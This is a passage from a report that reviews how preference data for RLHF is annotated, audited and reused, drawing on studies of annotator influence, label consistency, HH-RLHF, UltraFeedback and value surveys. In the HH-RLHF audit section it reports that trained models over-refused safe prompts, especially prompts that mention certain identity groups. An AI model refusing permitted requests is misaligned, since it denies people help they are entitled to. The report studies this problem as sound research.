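GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels a great deal. Without help, the majority of annotators applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With the suggestions on screen, they applied 81–87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't bring the figure below that range. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, the share that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to 38%. Unaided annotators found one theme, basing decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. An analyst using the assisted labels would reach a different account of why people chose to be vaccinated.

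Some of this could be an improvement, because anyone choosing from 20 themes will forget a few and a suggestion can remind them. Assisted annotators also passed basic comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they weren't simply clicking through. But we can't tell from the labels whether the model reminded people of what they thought or changed their minds. Schroeder and colleagues also found that GPT-4 appeared much more accurate when they scored it against labels that its suggestions had influenced. Its F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

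Preference projects use this kind of help too. Skywork, for example, had language models draft its annotators' guidelines. The size of the effect may differ when annotators choose between two answers instead of searching for themes. A developer who measures quality by agreement would see model suggestions as a success, even if the annotators agreed mainly because they had all read the same suggestion.

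### Paying for a conversation first

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, took the opposite approach by spending more time on each person. Sheza Munir also led *The Consensus Trap*, which criticised the refusal to pay for dissent. In the new experiment, 104 people each rated the harm in ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before starting, 60 of them read a short story about a local dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own experience. The chatbot's software then turned each conversation into a first-person account that the annotator could consult while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

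The conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. It also spread the ratings more evenly over the five options, raising their entropy from 1.88 to 2.05 bits out of a possible 2.32. In a sample of 240 written reasons, the share that drew on the annotator's own position, such as a personal experience or group membership, rose from 21% to 51%.

Recruiting people with direct experience of the topic had less effect on its own. About half the participants had such experience, such as migrants rating posts about immigration. They found the posts more relevant to themselves than the other participants did, but their harm ratings weren't significantly different. This supports the suspicion from the workplace studies that a more diverse workforce won't change the labels much if people set their own views aside. However, the study had few participants, and the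 researchers had written the posts so that readers with different experiences would disagree.

The conversation may also have led people to think that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the wider spread of ratings is evidence against it, since such an impression should push everyone's ratings the same way. Their argument isn't conclusive, because an impression that influenced only some people would raise both the average and the spread.

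The median session lasted 51.4 minutes with the conversation and 43.8 without. At the study's pay of 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, the extra time costs about $1.90 to $2.50 per person, or 19 to 25 cents for each of ten labels. If one conversation were enough for a hundred labels, the cost would fall to about 2 cents each, but the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts that long.

### Answers with no preference behind them

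More varied labels help only if they reflect views that people actually hold. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference datasets contain many such answers, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine annotators' judgements.

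They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to click something. A constructed preference is one someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it reflects a little of what they care about but could change with the wording. A measurement artifact comes from misreading the task or losing attention. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

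Bradley-Terry training can't distinguish a firmly divided public from annotators who have no view and click at random, just as it can't tell mild preferences from firm ones. The difference matters because a developer might offer users a choice of style if half the public firmly wants bluntness, but there is no preference to accommodate if annotators are clicking at random.

The paper proposes that developers check annotators' consistency by repeating a question later, rewording it, swapping the order of the answers, or asking several questions about the same value. A person with a genuine preference should respond consistently. These checks can't detect when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because both may apply their own meaning consistently.

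Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

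These numbers are weak evidence of how common each kind is. The researchers looked only at inconsistent cases and inferred the cause largely from the content, reasoning, for example, that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden content, and the researchers classed none of the four as non-attitudes. The evidence that people answer without any view is therefore strongest for small talk, where such answers matter least.

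The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to the paper's main concern. In it, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent apart from wording. Ratings were usually fairly stable within these pairs. In 71% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are a small basis for a general claim, and one researcher decided which wordings were equivalent.

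### What filtering removes

The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If this is right, much of what a safety dataset records could depend on a routine cleaning step.

The detailed results show smaller effects than the headline figures suggest. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. To get verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators per prompt and took the majority view. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. Those 28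 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. If it does, the recommended filter, which keeps only the consistent half, would change the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

The measure of inconsistency in PluriHarms is a bigger problem. Annotators didn't rate the same prompt twice, so the study compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose one annotator rates five requests about weapons at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because some are about museum pieces and others about bombs, while another rates all five at 90. The first may count as less consistent even if she would give the same ratings tomorrow.

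This strengthens the objection that filtering could remove minorities or tired workers instead of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that age, sex, race, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter doesn't target an identifiable group. With only 97 annotators in that analysis, they can't rule out small effects. A filter can also remove a viewpoint without removing a demographic group. In this dataset, the less consistent annotators rated content as considerably less harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65), so filtering them out makes the dataset stricter. The researchers see this as evidence that unstable answers bias the data towards permissiveness, but people who judge each request on its details may find fewer of them harmful.

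The researchers respond to the concern about tired workers by noting that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and type of content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But someone can pass an attention check and still be tired an hour later, and tired people may well be more easily swayed by wording. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

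Repeating questions would be a fairer test than measuring spread. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. Most widely used preference datasets contain no repeats, and at that price, cost is a poor explanation for their absence. Repeats would also let a developer keep an annotator whose views are unusual but stable, whereas a check for agreement with other annotators would not.

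### Unstable labels in training

An annotator's written reason for a choice, even a fluent one, is weak evidence of a settled preference. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people on Prolific chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had turned down. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people may forget which text they picked or feel awkward about objecting.

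Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. With 10% of labels swapped at random, a small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. For a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33%. Swapping the 30% of labels where the reward model's scores for the two answers were closest did far more damage than swapping the 30% where they were furthest apart. If disputes about values tend to be close calls, unstable labels would do the most harm there. The swaps were artificial, though, and the experiment doesn't show how many labels in a real dataset are unstable.

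### Low pay and time limits remain untested

The best-measured effects of cheap annotation conditions are that quick choices can depend heavily on response length and that model suggestions pull labels towards the model's own. Low pay and tight time limits may plausibly affect value judgements, but this has not been shown. The only experiment on pay used photographs, set no time limit, and tested a bonus for accuracy rather than a lower wage. None of these studies shows that hurried or badly paid people more often give answers that don't reflect a stable preference. Only Wu and Bansal and colleagues tested how changes in the labels affected a reward model.

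A direct test could have two groups of 100 people judge the same 40 pairs of answers to value-laden questions, then judge 15 of them again later. One group would have at most a minute per judgement, and the other would take about three. At £9 an hour plus Prolific's fee of a third, the test would cost about £4,400, around 1% of the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes.

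## Audits of reused preference datasets

A developer who can't afford new judgements can download old ones for free. Reuse saves annotators' wages and the work of negotiating a contract, writing instructions and collecting early batches that go to waste. Popular datasets are also more likely to help, since earlier teams have trained working models on them. Researchers also reuse data from earlier papers because, if they tested a new training method on new data, they couldn't tell whether the method or the data improved the model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* contrasts the ideal, in which developers spend time and money on data tailored to each application, with the common practice of training reward models on a few public datasets.

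Outsiders can inspect these datasets, unlike most companies' own, and several teams have audited them.

### What goes into a typical mixture

Developers often pool several datasets. RLHFlow, an open project for training models with human feedback, combined eight. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) trained reward models on this mixture and listed the number of pairs from each source in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. The shares below are calculated from their counts, which total 796,391 pairs.

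| Source | Pairs | Share | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 42.7% | GPT-4's judgements of answers to varied requests |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 20.3% | Reasoning problems |
| HH-RLHF, helpful half only | 115,396 | 14.5% | Crowdworkers' choices |
| SHP | 93,301 | 11.7% | Reddit users' votes |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 4.7% | Human ratings of several qualities |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 3.4% | Expert comparisons of safety and helpfulness |
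| Distilabel-Capybara | 14,811 | 1.9% | GPT-4's judgements of conversations |
| Distilabel-Orca | 6,926 | 0.9% | GPT-4's judgements of conversations |

Only one source is devoted to safety, and it supplies about one pair in 30. GPT-4 made at least 45% of the judgements in the mixture, so a developer who uses it to teach a model "human preferences" is relying largely on another model's judgements.

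The number of pairs overstates UltraFeedback's variety because many pairs share a prompt. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts. Four answers make six possible pairs, and each prompt appears in the mixture more than five times on average. With only one pair per prompt, UltraFeedback would make up 12% of a smaller mixture, and the safety set would make up 5%.

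RLHFlow's selection leaves out the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data, which Meta had used to train Llama 2's safety reward model. That half's known faults are a more likely reason than price, since both halves are free.

Pooling also discards detail that annotators were already paid to record, because the easiest format for combining a detailed dataset with simpler ones is a pair of answers with the preferred one marked. HelpSteer's annotators rated several qualities of each answer, but Ye and colleagues trained only on which answer was preferred, to reflect a realistic setting in which such ratings aren't available.

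These datasets remain in use in 2026. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) started with UltraFeedback's prompts and used its original pairs as a baseline. They name Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models trained on this kind of machine-judged preference data. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (September 2026) built a test of annotator bias from UltraFeedback's prompts and answers because they knew of no public dataset in which identifiable annotators had judged answers carrying a marker of gender or race.

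### What "harmless" came to mean

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the most closely examined of these datasets. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 1,000 citations of it and more than 200 models trained on it. The audit focuses on the harmlessness half, for which Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model but did not define harm for them.

The researchers first used a clustering algorithm to group the workers' prompts by subject. The ten groups included racist language, theft, privacy, violence and drugs, as well as one for prompts that weren't really meant to provoke anything. One worker asked the model what it would write with the letters in its alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crime. The dataset doesn't label severity, so a reward model gives equal weight to a pair about soup and a pair about murder.

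Chehbouni and colleagues then worked out a set of categories by reading 400 conversations and applied it to another 4,200, a tenth of the harmlessness half. They looked only at the answer the dataset marks as preferred. In 11.8% of conversations, this answer was acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, the answer was harmless only because the model had produced nonsense, repeated the question or misunderstood it. In the remaining 43.7%, the answer was harmful, and the worker had presumably preferred it because the other one was worse.

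Only one researcher labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but acceptable answers would be the majority only if the labelling errors were very large. In this dataset, "harmless" mostly means less harmful than the alternative or too confused to do damage.

Preferred answers that are harmful or confused are less of a problem for a reward model, because it can still correctly learn which of two bad answers is less harmful. They are more of a problem in the common procedure that Chehbouni and colleagues followed, which first trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers, including the harmful and confused ones, and only then applies DPO.

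To see what models learn from the data, the researchers used three small, old models without extensive safety training. They trained each one on the helpful half alone, on both halves, and on both halves minus any prompts containing one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim", "young" or "American". They tested the resulting models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that look unsafe. The table shows how often each model refused the safe prompts (before the slash) and the unsafe ones (after it).

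| Training data | GPT-2 Large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful half only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Both halves | 33.7% / 61.2% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 26.0% / 62.5% |
| Both halves, no identity terms | 23.2% / 49.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse unsafe requests, but the models also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Some of these apparent refusals were probably failures to understand. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on both halves, sometimes in a statement that it didn't understand the question. This is to be expected if nearly half of the preferred answers in the harmlessness data are failures.

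Refusal rates also varied by identity group. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on both halves refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Words such as "old" and "young" are relatively common in the helpful half, whereas "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half, where the workers were trying to provoke the model. Removing prompts with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every group, which supports the idea that the model had linked the words themselves with refusing.

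So the model avoids questions about certain groups, even if no annotator thought it should. Annotation costs explain little of this. Anthropic left harm undefined because it wanted variety, and a worker would have needed only a second or two to click a button for "neither answer is acceptable." The weak models of the time also contributed, since workers couldn't choose a thoughtful refusal when no model had written one.

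Chehbouni and colleagues also read 100 of the papers that Google Scholar ranks as most relevant among those citing Anthropic's work. Fewer than half are about safety. Most use the dataset as a general benchmark for learning from preferences, or cite the work as background. Half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", usually as an unavoidable result of making models safe. Bai and colleagues had presented the trade-off as a possible limitation of their data. The two aims do sometimes conflict, since instructions for a murder can't be both helpful and harmless. But they don't conflict when a model refuses a safe question because it contains the word "Hispanic", and researchers who expect a trade-off have less reason to look for a fault in the data.

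### Counting values in conversations

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often different human values appear in a whole dataset. They compiled seven values from articles in nine journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies. Five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF. In a trial on 200 conversations, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

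Two values covered two thirds of the conversations. Information seeking, the pursuit of facts for immediate use, accounted for 37.0%, and wisdom and knowledge, the pursuit of deeper understanding, for 30.8%. Duty and accountability followed with 9.5%, civility and tolerance with 7.6%, empathy and helpfulness with 6.1%, and well-being and peace with 5.9%. Justice, which includes human and animal rights, came last with 3.1%.

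The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, WebGPT (OpenAI's comparisons of answers to questions) and Alpaca GPT-4 (instructions with GPT-4's responses).

| Value | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
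| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The researchers checked 500 of the classifier's labels by hand and found that 84% were right. The classifier was weakest on empathy and well-being, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.65, so the counts for those two are the least reliable.

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets lean towards useful information and away from social and civic values, and they worry about the use of models trained on them in medicine or law enforcement. The pattern in the counts is clear, but it mostly reflects what people asked about. In one of their examples of justice, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant hardly defends justice, replying, "Are you sure you want to do that?" For WebGPT, the researchers classified each question together with the first answer listed, whether or not people had preferred it.

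The first two columns of the table are almost identical. This could mean that annotators' choices had nothing to do with these values, or that the classifier often didn't process the answers they were judging. The preferred and rejected texts differ only in the last answer, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (word pieces) of each text. Cui and colleagues put the average prompt in the helpful half of HH-RLHF, including earlier turns of the conversation, at about 186 tokens. If the classifier kept the beginning of each text, as such classifiers normally do, it would often have cut off the last answer entirely.

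The result also depends on the list of values. Many people wouldn't say that a request for the nearest vaccination clinic expresses a value. Without the two information categories, the hand-labelled conversations split fairly evenly, with 29% for duty, 24% for civility, 19% for empathy, 18% for well-being and 10% for justice. The same answer can also fall into different categories under different lists. When a user compared Latinos to rats, the assistant apologised and replied that its system didn't work that way. Obi and colleagues give this as an example of civility and tolerance, but in the scheme of Chehbouni and colleagues it might well count as a failure to understand.

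More basically, a value can appear often in a dataset without influencing training. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 pairs both answers are equally informative, and that 20 pairs contain one respectful answer and one insulting one. Counting how often each value appears would rank information far above respect. But a reward model learns only from differences between the answers in a pair, so it learns nothing from the 900 pairs about how much information matters, though it can learn something about respect from 20 consistent choices.

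### What a reward model picks up

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured influence more directly. They had GPT-4 mark each text in HH-RLHF as having or lacking 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities Anthropic wanted the data to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were traits that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then asked how well the features account for the reward model's scores, using the regression

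$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r(t)$ is the score of a text $t$ from pair $i$, and $f_k(t)$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for what the two texts in a pair share, mainly the prompt. Each coefficient $\beta_k$ is the number of points feature $k$ adds when the other listed features stay the same. Because of $\alpha_i$, a feature affects the estimates only in pairs where one text has it and the other doesn't, which avoids the main weakness of counting.

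The researchers compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The first was trained on three datasets covering summaries, web answers and instructions, and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the first model gives a harmless answer a 30% chance of beating an otherwise identical harmful one, and the second gives it an 89% chance. The harmlessness data had this large effect even though it makes up only about a quarter of HH-RLHF. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

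This reflects well on the dataset and is consistent with the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, who found that many preferred answers were only the less harmful of two.

The second reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs it had trained on, compared with 43% for the first. On 8% of pairs, the first model agreed with the annotator but the second did not. Some of the labels may be mistakes. Where both reward models disagreed with the annotator and GPT-4 rated one answer higher, GPT-4 agreed with the annotator only 34% of the time. But language models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove the annotator wrong.

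GPT-4 gave both answers the same yes-or-no marks for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. If most pairs really are that similar, much of the annotation budget was spent on choices that mattered little. But two answers can both be marked helpful even when one is clearly better. Revel and colleagues also found many pairs indistinguishable when they read them, but they warn that some of the feature labels change when a different language model assigns them. A regression can also mislead. If harmless answers tend to share a trait that isn't on the list of features, such as a stock phrase, the estimated effect of harmlessness will include the effect of that trait.

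The researchers also had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The second reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive the text sounded accounted for part of the drop, although nobody had asked the annotators to reward a positive tone.

### Four scores reduced to one pair

Cui and colleagues used AI instead of human annotators for UltraFeedback, citing limits of money, time and knowledge. At Lambert's 2026 prices, 340,025 human comparisons would cost at least $340,000, and the same number of AI judgements would cost less than $3,400.

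UltraFeedback took its prompts from six public collections and its answers from 17 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. Four randomly chosen models answered each prompt, and each was told to follow a principle such as honesty. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also gave a reason for each score and wrote a separate critique of every answer.

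This is far more detail than Anthropic or OpenAI collected from people, which supports the view that price had limited the earlier formats. The detail also helped predict human choices. Reward models that Cui and colleagues trained on the average of the four scores, along with some human datasets, were right 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for models trained on a single overall score.

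To check GPT-4's judgement, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. It agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Cui and colleagues see this as a sign that GPT-4 captures collective preferences. That would also make it a poor substitute for anyone who regularly disagrees with the majority. In addition, three students can't represent the public.

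The version that many developers use leaves out most of the detail. The Zephyr team needed pairs of answers to train with DPO. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how, for each prompt, they kept the answer with the highest GPT-4 score and chose one of the other three at random as the rejected answer. Suppose one answer scores 5 for instruction-following, 4 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while another scores 4, 5, 5 and 2. If the overall score is the average, the first answer wins by 4.25 to 4. The training pair records only that the first answer won, not that it was less honest and less truthful.

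As with Anthropic's eight-point scale, the training method discarded detail that already existed, so annotation cost can't explain the loss. A developer who wants to give honesty more weight can still build different pairs from the original scores without paying for new annotations.

In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* tested which values the reduced labels favour. The audit scored 500 random pairs of answers with three reward models. Two general-purpose models, from Skywork and the ArmoRM project, agreed with UltraFeedback's ranking on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third, the part of ArmoRM that rates safety, was trained on a separate safety dataset and agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below the 50% expected by chance. *Helpful or Safe?* concludes that the labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, rather than a universal notion of quality.

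The first part of the evidence is fairly convincing, since the Skywork model reproduced most of UltraFeedback's labels without having trained on that dataset. The safety result is harder to interpret. The safety scores agreed with the labels on 226 pairs, where chance would give 250. If most pairs concern essays or code, where neither answer is dangerous, a safety scorer has little basis for ranking them and should agree about half the time. The small shortfall could arise because fuller answers score well for helpfulness and a little worse for safety. Showing that the labels sacrifice safety would require examining pairs in which one answer is clearly safer.

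None of the four scores measured safety, so reducing them to one pair can't have removed it, either. Cui and colleagues write that they didn't set out to include safety conversations, and warn that models trained on the data might produce toxic text if someone provokes them. A fifth score would have cost little because an AI did the scoring. Safety is missing because the dataset was built to make open models more capable assistants, and developers who reuse it for general training get data designed for that purpose.

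### Keeping old data and repairing it

Despite these faults, there is a strong case for reusing public datasets, because they give researchers common data for comparing methods. UltraFeedback's MIT licence also allows almost any use, so a university group that could never afford a $500,000 contract can still train a competitive model. Finally, outsiders can check public data for faults. Audits found problems in Anthropic's dataset partly because Anthropic released it, while nobody else can check whether other companies' private data is any better.

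Relabelling is the simplest repair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) replaced GPT-4's judgements of UltraFeedback pairs with those of PairRM, a model that compares answers. The purpose was to have the same judge label both datasets being compared, not to correct a fault, but it shows how easy relabelling is. At Lambert's prices, AI judges could relabel the roughly 42,000 pairs in the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset for less than $420. Relabelling can correct a wrong choice between two answers, but it can't help when both are harmful or confused.

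Filtering can remove such pairs, but it may leave little data. If 11.8% of the preferred answers in the harmlessness half are acceptable, a developer who keeps only those is left with about 5,000 pairs. Filtering by topic also has side effects. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed prompts with identity terms, GPT-2 refused fewer safe prompts but also fewer unsafe ones, and Pythia refused slightly more of the safe ones. They meant the filter as an experiment and advise against treating the filtered data as an improved dataset.

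A developer can also keep the labels unchanged and correct for a known bias during training. Ferrara and colleagues add one number per annotator to DPO for how much that person favours a chosen attribute, such as length. They ended UltraFeedback answers with signatures that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour some names. After ordinary DPO, a model that had used both kinds of signature equally used the favoured kind 96% of the time. Their method removed 81–95% of that shift. On MultiPref, which has real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in answer length that DPO causes.

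Ferrara and colleagues also prove that if all the annotators lean towards longer answers, no audit of this kind can determine from the labels whether they share a bias or longer answers really are better. This is because adding a constant to every annotator's bias and subtracting it from the reward for length leaves every predicted choice the same. More labels from the same annotators won't resolve the question, so somebody has to decide whether to treat the preference for length as a bias or a value.

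None of these repairs adds subjects missing from the prompts or answers that no model wrote. Melikidze and colleagues instead generate new answers with 30 open models and choose two per prompt to send to an AI judge. Their best methods pick pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. Models trained on these pairs needed as little as one sixth of the judgements to match or beat models trained on conventionally chosen pairs. That makes new data much cheaper, which should help most in languages and specialist fields where human labels are expensive. But choosing pairs with a likely clear winner leaves less of the budget for close calls, including those in which two good answers reflect different values.

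## Population surveys set beside models' answers

An audit can show what a dataset contains, but not how well it matches what the public wants. To find out, researchers survey broad samples of people and compare their views with what models write. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which turned American opinion polls into OpinionQA, a test for models. According to *CommunityBench* (2026), their study found that many models lean towards the values of particular demographic groups.

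Opinion polls are an indirect guide to what people want from a chatbot. Someone who opposes abortion may still want a neutral answer to a question about it. Models can also express different values in a questionnaire than in ordinary conversation. Two later projects therefore asked people to judge chatbot answers directly.

### PRISM: a wide pool on a small budget

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person first completed a survey about their background, their values and how an AI should behave. They then held about six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored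 as a number from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at a time. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so wages came to about £15,750. If Prolific added a fee of a third of wages, the total was about £21,000, or 31 pence for each of the 68,371 rated answers. This total is roughly a twentieth of the $500,000 contract Lambert describes, but it excludes the researchers' time and the cost of building the interface.

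The researchers found it harder to recruit the right people than to pay them. Prolific could match samples to the census only in the UK and the US, and required at least 300 people in each. Its workers elsewhere are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas for each region. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

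Participants agreed that a model's answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether a model should match their values. Ratings for that averaged 54 and were spread across the whole scale.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the US sample as a whole at least as well as the models chosen by representative groups, but non-white participants were worse off, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss.

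No model was most people's favorite. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. The models date from 2023, so their rankings no longer matter much. But the 1,500 participants could rate only what the 21 models had written, a limitation shared by any dataset built this way.

### What 15,000 people chose

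Zhang, Milli and colleagues investigated this limit at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), first released in 2025. To describe how answers differ in values, they used two dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The pair had analysed which answers tend to go together in the World Values Survey, a long-running questionnaire in many countries.

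One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, while secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival to self-expression. Survival values prioritise economic and physical security, and Inglehart and Welzel link them with low levels of trust and tolerance. Self-expression values favour personal autonomy, protection of the environment, equality for women and gay people, and a say in public decisions.

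The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with stage fright or a wedding toast, and chose the best of four answers. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. About 70% of the requests tested one of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions.

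A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In all five countries, scores clustered around balanced, but a substantial share of people fell in each of the four corners. The countries closely resembled each other, and most of the variation was within them. For everyday requests like these, a developer could therefore find much of this variety without recruiting abroad.

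Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer the same requests in their own words. A judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. The judge was right 80–91% of the time on answers whose values the researchers had already labelled. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and the models matched only 41% of people's scores.

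That figure is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. It leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans preferred 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random choices would give 25%, so people often liked a standard model answer even when they had alternatives. The researchers left these choices out because the Llama answer usually leaned the same way as one of the other three, which gave that side two of the four options. When they included them, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

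Leaving out the Llama choices also leaves little data on each person. An American saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions and, at the average rate, chose the Llama answer to eight or nine of them, leaving about three choices per dimension. Someone picking at random among the other three answers would score at or above the midpoint 17 times in 27 on one dimension, and about 40% of the time on both. If the lowest model scores lie near the midpoint, random choices would produce almost the published 41%. That figure alone can't establish that people hold settled values that the models ignore, though this doesn't show that they chose at random.

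Newer models may also behave differently. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with World Values Survey results. But it examines whether naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers closer to those of people in that country, not which values the model shows when the prompt names no country.

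### The answer that nobody could choose

The study's main finding about datasets doesn't depend on the 41%. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one about healing taking time. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious annotator has to choose one of them, and the dataset then records a preference for a secular reply.

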